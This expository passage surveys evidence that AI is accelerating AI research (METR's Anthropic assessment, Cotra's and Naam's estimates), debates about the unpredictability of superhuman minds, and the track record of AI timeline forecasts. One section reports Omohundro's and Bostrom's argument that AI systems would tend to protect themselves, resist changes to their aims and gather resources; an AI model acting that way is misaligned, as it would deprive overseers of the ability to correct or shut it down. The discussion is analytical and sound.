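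Tasks that AI can't yet do cause a different kind of delay. If AI does nine-tenths of a research project a hundred times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole project goes only about nine times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than ten times faster. The remaining tenth would limit the pace until AI learned to do it too, and then the pace could jump. In *Lossy self-improvement*, the researcher Lambert (2026) accepted that coding assistants had set up a year or more of rapid progress, but argued that this kind of self-improvement would not lead to a fast takeoff.

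Chips are the slowest ingredient to increase. Davidson and colleagues therefore describe two further feedback loops besides software. In one, AI designs better chips and better ways to make them. In the other, robots build the factories. They give these rough figures:

| Loop | Delay each time round | Room to grow before physical limits | Chance it can accelerate by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a model | 10 trillion-fold | about 50% |
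| Chip technology | many months to make enough new chips | a further millionfold | about 65% |
| Chip production | years to build factories | a further 100,000-fold, and more with solar power from space | about 80% |

The loops most likely to sustain themselves are also the slowest. If robots can build every part of a chip factory, including more robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in their design makes growth accelerate. The chip-technology figure is supported by past data, since each doubling of spending on hardware research has gone with about five doublings in the computation a dollar buys. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that all three loops together would accelerate at about 90%, so a weak software loop may delay an explosion by the time it takes to build factories without preventing it. These odds are judgements, and they leave out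 obstacles that people might create, such as regulation or war.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The debate long had to rely on estimates from public data. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let outsiders from METR measure its research. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. Its team worked from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The team saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computation and staffing, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

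METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI ability. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace of progress had doubled, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the findings.

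METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, without AI, Anthropic's pace would be about 1.2 times its old pace instead of 1.9 times. Most of the help came from AI assisting people, and METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more.

Causes other than AI feedback probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four public measures. The apparent cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Human researchers could have developed these models without feedback from AI.

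*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that METR's estimate of the doubling ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is a return to normal. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may be improving less on work that is harder to check. But METR noted that the index had sometimes understated how much more useful the models had become in practice.

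Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, and that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. There is some reason to think that Anthropic had not been exaggerating, because METR also compared the company's public risk report from August with private data and found that it "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

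*Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional piece by Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, describes the sceptics' replies. Some complained that the published report lacked rigour, largely because of the redactions. Others pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computation was growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully answer the second complaint. A company can spend more on running AI assistants and on experiments while its training runs grow at the usual rate, and in that case the extra research labour comes from paying for more chips.

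### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra (2026) worked out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see its blacked-out parts.

A model's abilities come from both training compute and better software. Training compute did not grow any faster, so Cotra reasoned that software had to supply all the extra progress. If each had contributed half the old pace, software would now have to improve three times as fast as before for the overall pace to double. If software had contributed two-thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. The size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain, so she widened the range to between two and three.

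She then assumed that labour and experiments are about equally important to software research. In that case, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a company needs more and more help from AI to hold the new pace. Anthropic had already been going faster for months, so Cotra raised her estimate to about ten times.

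She meant ten times the labour as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside. Having ten times as many staff would be different, because they would spend much of their time coordinating.

The starting figure is a rough measurement, the split between compute and software and the equal weights are assumptions, and the final move to ten is a judgement. The result depends most on the weights. If software has to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour has to rise about sixfold with an exponent of one-half, less than fourfold with 0.7, and about 21-fold with 0.3. The starting figure matters too. If the true acceleration is 1.4, as METR's comparison with other companies suggests, the same method with an even split gives only about three times the labour.

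Cotra found some support in Anthropic employees' reports of their own productivity. Users of the company's best internal model reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR, however, regarded these polls as very weak evidence. Employees answered quickly and informally on Slack, and one person working faster doesn't speed up the company by the same amount.

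Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, had used a different method in July. Anthropic had reported that each contributor was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and estimated how much a researcher's total output would rise. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, a standard formula multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Every model he tried gave a multiplier above two.

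Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with his estimate, which depends on how much the extra code is worth. If AI writes 1.5 times as many lines for the same job, and half the new code has little value, the eightfold rise shrinks to 2.7-fold and the researcher's gain to 1.6-fold. But the estimate covers only coding, so it could instead be too low. It describes the spring, whereas Cotra's tenfold estimate describes October. Both can be right only if AI's help grew several times over in a few months, or if it helped a great deal with work other than coding.

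### Whether the gains outrun the costs

If doubling the pace took ten times the labour, extra labour brings sharply diminishing returns. With the even split and Cotra's other assumptions, reaching four times the old pace would take about 49 times the old labour, not counting the extra labour needed because ideas have become harder to find. That increase in labour could come quickly if AI's help keeps doubling every few months, as the staff polls suggest, but might never come if the help levels off. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year.

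The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop is far too weak for this. In September 2026 he estimated that it would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. On a scale where 1 is self-sustaining, that puts it at 0.1 to 0.2, compared with the 1.2 that Davidson and colleagues prefer. He acknowledged he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

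Noahpinion summarises Naam's reasons: OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of research, each gain in ability produces a smaller gain in research speed, and sustaining the acceleration takes exponentially more computation and money. Naam also said there was no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating. METR's report, six weeks later, is strong evidence against this, at least at Anthropic. It doesn't refute his other points, because a company can go twice as fast and still face steeply diminishing returns.

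The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion also summarised, accepted that progress had accelerated but found that each unit of progress was costing more. They fitted an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

AI research can keep speeding itself up even if each advance takes more work than the last. In the runaway case in the first table, each doubling takes 1.74 times as much research as the one before, but it also doubles the number of artificial researchers, so the loop accelerates. To rule out a runaway, the research needed has to more than double each time. The National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* describes another way to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.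 In its model, advances in one field raise productivity in others, and the extra output pays for more research. Together these effects can outweigh the added difficulty. That loop runs through the wider economy, so it would be slower than one inside a single company.

Naam's follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, disputes the assumption that doubling the number of copies doubles the amount of research. He looked at experiments in which many AI agents worked in parallel. They solved many problems faster, but he found that the gains on harder problems shrank very quickly and might stop altogether. In the formula, this would make λ much less than 1. He admitted that there was little data, and his most dramatic comparison extrapolates from around a hundred agents to a billion. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid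 flow, counts against his argument, since many people credit it to a large group of agents.

Patel replies to the sceptics that AI research resembles mathematics, because in both a model can check its answers and practise thousands of times. Where that is possible, models have gone from poor to better than the best people within a few years. An AI already works at about ten times human speed and never sleeps, so he expects an automated researcher to get through about 50 times as much in a week as a person does. This avoids Naam's objection to crowds, because each researcher is faster. But even a researcher this fast has to wait for training runs to finish, and the most important ideas may only be testable in a full-size run. McCandlish reported METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

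If Cotra is right that the gains compound, Anthropic's pace should climb well past double over the next year without faster growth in training compute. If the feedback loop is as weak as Naam thinks, the speed-up should instead fade once AI has taken over the tasks it can do. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and it said it was not confident in its latest view.

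## Whether anything can be known about life beyond the threshold

If AI research does speed itself up past human ability, people will share the world with minds more capable than their own. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, the notes for a talk to the Long Now Foundation, wrote that events after that point are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". He added that this makes long-term thinking impractical almost by definition. The argument behind the claim is short:

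1. Nobody can predict what a mind smarter than their own will do.
2. Once such minds exist, they will decide what happens.
3. So nobody can predict what happens after they arrive.

After publishing a story about a chimpanzee with human intelligence, Vinge tried a similar one about a human with superhuman intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The anecdote opens *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI safety ideas. The entry also gives the usual argument that we can't always predict what a smarter mind will do. Anyone who could always name Deep Blue's next move could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making that move.

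Vinge chose a flatworm because he meant a difference in kind as well as speed. In his 1993 essay, he asks whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog time, would ever produce a human insight. A sped-up human would be much easier to predict, because they would still want what people want.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky used chess to distinguish predicting someone's actions from predicting their outcome. He could not guess the next move of Garry Kasparov or of "Mr. G", a lesser grandmaster. In any given position his best guess would be the same for both men, namely whatever move looked best to him. Yet his belief that Kasparov was the better player was testable, because it implied that Kasparov would win. Likewise, a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport through a strange city can't predict each turn,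 but he can be confident of catching his flight.

Arbital calls this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty". As a player gets stronger, you become less sure of their next move but more sure of the result. To show how this differs from ordinary ignorance, the entry imagines a player called RandomBlue. Before each move, Deep Blue's opponent assigns a probability to every legal reply, and RandomBlue picks its reply at random according to those probabilities. The opponent's predictions for the next move are the same for both machines, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. An unexpected move by Deep Blue is bad news for him because it probably has a strength he missed, while the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

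One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that nobody can calculate a pinball's path either, yet everyone knows it ends up in the hole at the bottom. Another reader replied that the chances of each bounce are enough to work out where a pinball ends up, whereas predicting the result of a chess game also requires knowing that Kasparov is trying to win.

The chess example is limited because the rules of chess fix the goal, while nothing fixes the goal of a superintelligence. By Yudkowsky's account, he had to know that the friend driving him wanted him to make his flight, could plan a route, and knew the city. A superintelligence would plan well and know a great deal, but nobody can assume what it would want. If its goal is known, a very capable mind is easier to forecast than an incompetent one, because it will probably succeed. The difficulty therefore comes from not knowing the goal, rather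 than from great intelligence itself.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took a hopeful view in 1998. Because people will build superintelligent minds, he reasoned, we can learn about the future by asking what the builders will value. He imagined a small number of "tracks", each leading to whatever state of the world a particular value ranks highest. This assumes that the builders make no serious mistake, and much of his later book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about how easily they could make one. Companies today shape a model's goals through training but can't yet reliably check the result. Even knowing a superintelligence's goal would leave much about the future unknown. Bostrom pointed out that if it wanted as much pleasure as possible in the universe, it might still be hard to compute what such a universe would look like. Similarly, Yudkowsky could predict that Kasparov would win a chess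 game but not what the final position would be.

### What Vinge conceded

Bostrom wrote those remarks for a symposium organised by Hanson, who invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea and received 13 responses (*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, 1998). Vinge replied, and a two-week public discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Vinge was used to critics who doubted that machines could ever match people, but most of Hanson's contributors accepted that they could and objected instead to the claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

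Hanson attacked the comparison with animals. Vinge was then using a goldfish, and Hanson argued that a goldfish fails to understand people because, unlike them, it can't think abstractly about anything. People also have a developed science of minds, and groups of them already manage systems that no single member understands. He expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee the further ahead people look, as it always has, with no point where foresight abruptly ends. Damien Sullivan, another contributor, compared the gap between people and superhumans to the gap between an old computer and a new one with more memory and speed. On this view, a person with enough time and data could follow anything a superhuman worked out. That may be right in principle, but an explanation is no help to someone who has to act before they can finish following it.

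Hal Finney offered a better animal comparison in the mailing-list posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), observing that even insects predict people in the respects that matter to them. Butterflies flee large animals, including people, some of whom do want to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have done well by living with humans. Finney concluded that people might predict some simple things about superhumans without grasping their thoughts. Such predictions could still miss serious dangers, just as a cockroach that runs from footsteps does not foresee insecticide.

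In his reply, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that people might create superhuman intelligence within years, and that progress afterwards would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition that still favoured the strong version. He had also come to find it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman would be no deeper than a person's but would draw on vastly more unconscious processing. Such a being would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson, somewhat exasperated, wrote to the list that Vinge now seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Few people would dispute that version, and it leaves plenty that forecasters could still try to predict. Vinge evidently never gave up the stronger version altogether, since the line about the flatworm came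 nine years later.

### Limits that would bind any mind

The second step of the argument is that superhuman minds will decide what happens. Even if they do, they can't decide just anything.

Physics and mathematics rule some things out. The physicist Michael Nielsen reminded the symposium that signals faster than light appear to be impossible. He also gave the more surprising example of two groups who noticed in 1982 that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. They needed only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so people can learn some limits of future technology long before anyone builds it. Computer scientists have also proved that some problems, once they get large, take impractically long on any ordinary computer, whatever program it runs. These limits don't tell people what their lives will be like, including whether they will have jobs.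 Nielsen conceded that such limits are arguably not very interesting, and he was unsure how much anyone could say about future societies.

Reasoning from scarcity and competition gives a fuller picture of daily life. In a 2008 magazine article, Hanson applied ordinary economics to a world of intelligent machines. If copying a worker is as cheap as copying software, owners will keep making copies until a worker's wage falls to the cost of running one more. The world gets much richer, but people who live by selling their labour do badly unless they also own assets. According to Hanson's blog, Vinge credited the article with "spectacular insights" but added that weirdness "necessarily leaks" into its later part. The reasoning also assumes competition, because a single system that controlled everything could be wasteful without being undercut. Bostrom suspected that there might not be several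 independent competitors.

A third constraint comes from goals that help with nearly every other goal. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that systems with very different aims would tend to protect themselves, keep their aims from being altered, gather resources and improve their own abilities. They would protect themselves, for example, because a machine that has been switched off can't prove theorems or make paperclips. Bostrom developed the point in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), where he also argued that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence. In Arbital's illustration, explorers who found superconducting cables inside a giant alien machine could guess that the cables moved energy efficiently, even if they never learned what the energy was for. So a forecaster may know more about a mind's intermediate aims than about its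 final ones.

The prediction that advanced AI systems would try to preserve themselves and gather resources is substantial, and it is alarming because people need resources too. It is also vague, because a mind can gather resources by trading or by stealing. A system with a modest or short-lived aim might gain little from either, and the whole argument assumes an agent that pursues some goal steadily. Vinge's superhumans might not be such agents. In 1993 he expected minds that could copy and merge pieces of themselves and change size to suit a problem. It isn't obvious what self-preservation means for such a mind, or who counts as a competitor in its economy.

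Superhuman minds might also leave many human affairs alone. Nielsen remarked that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that people and bacteria both arguably dominate the Earth because they occupy different niches. Vinge liked this argument and suggested that the most advanced minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, though less advanced superhumans might remain on Earth with us.

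### Promises about an unknowable future

Anyone who calls the future unknowable cannot consistently claim that it will be good or bad, but few writers accept this limit. Vinge wrote in 1993 that the era after the Singularity could be "pretty bad", with human extinction a possibility. In the same essay he described a version with immortality and deep understanding between minds, then suggested that the new era would be too different to fit the frame of good and evil.

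Yudkowsky, who was still a teenager when he wrote for the symposium, admitted that he couldn't model the Singularity but declared it good and close to inevitable. Vinge felt a strong emotional pull towards these conclusions and distrusted them for that reason. He noted that many successful ideologies had paired "this is good" with "this is coming anyway", whether or not either was true. Yudkowsky is now among the best-known campaigners for halting AI development.

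Ignorance can still be a reason for caution. A hiker who finds a mushroom he can't identify should leave it alone if he has lunch in his bag, while a starving man might reasonably take the chance. The choice depends on how good the present is and how many of the possible outcomes are worse. But someone who says that most of the possible outcomes are worse is claiming to know something about the future, and usually supports that claim with the argument about shared intermediate goals.

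Bostrom also argued that if present actions had no foreseeable effect on the world after the threshold, nobody would have any reason to try to make the transition go well. Vinge's intuition was that superhumans were unknowable, but he wrote that in a slow takeoff it would be "a matter of life and death" to speculate about what they would be like.

### Popper's older argument

Karl Popper had already argued, without mentioning superhuman minds, that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, his book against theories that claim to have found the laws of history, he reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that scientific methods can't predict this growth. Popper's main target was Marxism, but, as Mises Wire points out, the argument doesn't depend on anything Marx taught. If it is sound, it also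 defeats Kurzweil's case for predicting the future.

Popper supports the premise about knowledge by arguing that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow, because then they would have discovered it today. He thought this argument was sound but short of a logical proof, according to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog essay on the book. He published a separate proof in *The Open Universe* (1982), which concludes that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. A superintelligence beyond the threshold would be such a predictor, so it might forecast people very well but couldn't foresee its own discoveries.

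Popper's argument rules out knowing in advance what a discovery will contain, but not predicting that it will come. When biologists began the Human Genome Project in 1990, they expected to read the human genome within about fifteen years, and they finished in thirteen, though none of them could have written down the sequence at the start. Popper himself accepted forecasts, such as those economists make, of what will happen under stated conditions. He denied only that anyone could predict historical developments so far as they depend on new knowledge.

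His argument applied just as well in 1900 or 1957, when no threshold was in sight, and people still made plans. Superintelligence speeds up change, because a faster researcher makes more unforeseeable discoveries each year. It may also bring new motives, which would make forecasts less reliable than the faster pace would. Nobody in 1800 could have described a telephone, but a sensible person might have guessed that people would pay to talk to distant relatives. Technology has repeatedly surprised people, while their wishes have stayed roughly the same. A forecaster can cope with a faster pace by looking less far ahead, but that won't tell him what the new minds want.

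### A horizon that moves

The forecast horizon is how far ahead a forecast still does better than a naive guess. Physicists can calculate a version of it for chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is e0 and errors grow at rate λ, the error after time t is e0·e^(λt). Setting this equal to the largest tolerable error, E, gives the horizon:

T = (1/λ) · ln(E/e0)

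The research group AI Impacts applied the idea to pinball. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the table's round disks, so λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. If the disks are 2.4 centimetres across, and a forecast fails once the error is as wide as a disk, then measuring the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre lets you predict between three and four bounces. Measuring it to the width of an atom, a million times better, lets you predict 12. Each tenfold improvement in measurement adds ln 10/ln 5, or about 1.4 bounces, however good the measurement was already. Weather forecasting has improved in a similar way, gaining about one day of useful forecast per decade with better satellites and computers.

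This kind of limit has no fixed location. Someone who measures the ball again later can predict the next 12 bounces. Some things remain predictable past the horizon. For example, the ball will end up in the hole, and July in Paris will be warmer than January.

On a mailing list, Michael Lorrey described the Singularity as a horizon. He argued that some people already found the internet incomprehensible, so they were past the horizon as seen from their own position. People whose intelligence grew along with the technology would keep seeing further ahead, and for them the Singularity would always lie in the future. Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human would see it as a horizon, but he still preferred "singularity", partly because "horizon" implies that the same person reaches it and carries on. An embryo becomes a child, he wrote, but it seems odd to say that the embryo has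 merely moved on to better things.

A fixed wall needs a stronger condition, that λ itself becomes infinite on a particular date. Suppose errors grow at a rate equal to one divided by the time left before that date. An error then grows tenfold during the first 90% of the wait and a hundredfold during the first 99%. A better forecaster can predict closer to the date, but no forecaster can predict past it. This is a mathematical form of Vinge's opaque wall, and like hyperbolic growth, it requires infinitely many steps in a finite time. Forethought's proof about intelligence explosions implies that there will be no such wall while training a leading model takes months, though the horizon could come uncomfortably close.

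History differs from a pinball table, and nobody has measured its λ, the rate at which small errors grow. The formula still helps to separate the two difficulties that superintelligence adds to forecasting. Faster discovery raises λ, which better information can offset only slightly. Not knowing a model's goals is more like having a large initial error, which researchers could shrink if they learned to inspect those goals.

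### If the threshold never comes

If superhuman minds are what make the future unpredictable, people should be able to see further ahead in a world without them. Vinge's 2007 talk explored such a world, although he still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. Without a Singularity, he said, planning more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal.

In a later talk, Vinge supposed that nobody ever works out how to write software that makes good use of powerful hardware. In 1998 he had offered a mock law for this, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", in which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each tenfold improvement in chips adds the same small amount. In the talk's scenario, large automation projects fail spectacularly. One bug in an air-traffic system could bring a dozen aircraft to the same point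 in space. Customers stop paying for faster chips, so Moore's law ends for lack of demand. By 2040 "nerds in old-folks homes" are wandering around asking where the Singularity went. Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams.

He had also said he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if programmers went on building software by conventional engineering, and on the Singularity if the most powerful systems began to look more biological and less predictable. AI companies now train their largest models instead of writing them line by line, and they buy chips as fast as manufacturers can make them, so by his test the Age of Failed Dreams looks less likely than it did in 2007.

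Vinge sketched three long-term futures that might follow it. In A Return to MADness, named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, nuclear rivalry revives under environmental stress and may end civilisation. In The Golden Age, population declines peacefully, everyone comes to live well, and people who expect to be alive in 500 years take the long view. In The Wheel of Time, civilisation falls and recovers repeatedly. Vinge found these cycles much more plausible than the golden age. He said the worst falls could kill everyone, but he couldn't say how far civilisation would fall or how long recovery would take.

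He noticed that he had kept saying "Who knows?" throughout the talk. Even after leaving out superhuman minds, he could not see very far ahead, and he blamed a lack of experience. Doctors learn which habits are dangerous by following thousands of people for decades, as in the heart study at Framingham, Massachusetts, but humanity has only one history to study. He proposed self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth, partly so that no single disaster could kill everyone. Over many centuries there might be hundreds or thousands of them, each with its own history, comparing results by radio.

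## How well AI progress has been forecast so far

Vinge complained that humanity has only one history to learn from, but people who forecast AI can also learn from past predictions. Researchers have published dated predictions since the 1950s, and many of the dates have passed.

### Dates for human-level machines

Early forecasters were far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The same year, Good thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his window has about four years left. Kurzweil forecast in 1999 that a computer would pass for human in conversation by 2029, and later bet $20,000 on it.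 In 2025 GPT-4.5 fooled most judges in five-minute chats, but his bet requires hours of questioning. He forecast the Singularity for 2045.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 16 to 25 years from the time they were writing, and experts' dates looked much like everyone else's.

AI Impacts, the group that did the pinball calculation, surveyed large numbers of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It asked them when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when there would be an even chance that machines could take over every occupation.

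| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for tasks hardly changed in six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in the following year. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. The dates for tasks and jobs are about seventy years apart, though they should nearly agree, since a machine that does every task better than people could presumably do every job. The wording of the question therefore affected the forecasts more than anything the researchers learned between surveys.

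The researchers surveyed in 2016 also expected AI to write a high-school essay by 2026 and drive a truck by 2027. ChatGPT was writing essays by the end of 2022, but driverless trucks didn't begin commercial runs until 2025, and only on a few routes.

### How METR's time horizon works

Nobody can grade a forecast of human-level AI until it arrives, and people would probably argue about it even then. Forecasts of a quantity that researchers measure every few months are easier to check. The most widely used such quantity is METR's task time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defined as the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

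METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. The length of each task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another four, the task counts as two hours long. The AI then attempts each task six times.

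METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is the S-curve Modis used for growth, except that here it falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon and s sets how sharply success falls off. If s is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks and 20% of the time on sixteen-hour tasks.

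The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model works on it, and models usually finish several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

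The March 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old set of tasks and 89 days on a larger one. METR updated the measure again in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold if it doubled every seven months.

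In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour. Extending the seven-month doubling trend would have predicted about seven hours by November 2026, and extending a four-month trend would have predicted 32. The real figure was around 40, so the first forecast would have been too low by a factor of almost six and the second nearly right. Both forecasts come from a straight line through METR's data, and they differ because the lines start in different years.

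In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the time horizon that METR would measure for the best AI models by the end of the year. As she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she set her median at 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with an 80th percentile of 40. About a month later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, and by November the best models had reached the top of her range.

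### Tasks too long to time

To measure a model's horizon well, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it can do. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show the limit of its ability. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model's 12-hour horizon estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

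It is also hard to time people on very long tasks. In the January version, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. The tasks it added in the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), are much longer, and their lengths are also estimates.

The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), a blogger who re-analysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation he tried. But if METR had consistently timed unusually fast or slow people, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. That error would not affect the doubling time, because multiplying every time by the same number shifts the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing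 its slope. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with the length of the task, for example because METR had given the hardest tasks to its best people. He could not test that without more data from METR.

The statistician Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in 2023 and OpenAI's o1 had one of 40 minutes at the end of 2024, so most of that tenfold gain was below 30 minutes, where gains are easier. A tenfold gain since then represents more progress.

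### AI 2027 and its authors' changing dates

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. In February 2026 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded the scenario's predictions for its first months.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the AI Futures Project, found that measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The group had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best public score that August was about 75%, and the paper calls this progress surprisingly slow. The 65% figure is an average by category, used because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. A plain average gives 75%, and the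 median is 84%.

*AI 2027*'s qualitative predictions held up better than its numerical ones. It predicted that consumer agents would struggle to find users while coding agents began to change programmers' work, and both happened. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) agreed, citing the weak results of OpenAI's shopping tool at Walmart. The scenario's leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its authors judged the real lead to be two months at most. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can yet grade claims about whether a model shares its makers' aims.

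At 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 become about 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 become about 51. That moves the scenario's takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors added as much as another year because they expected growth in computing power to slow. Over the rest of 2026, they moved their dates earlier again, towards the original ones.

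| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding is 2029, and co-author Eli Lifland's is the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines full automation of coding as the point where a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would let a company do without its human researchers.

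Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead found it difficult to turn time horizons into dates because nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation, or whether any finite one would (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). So they also began to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

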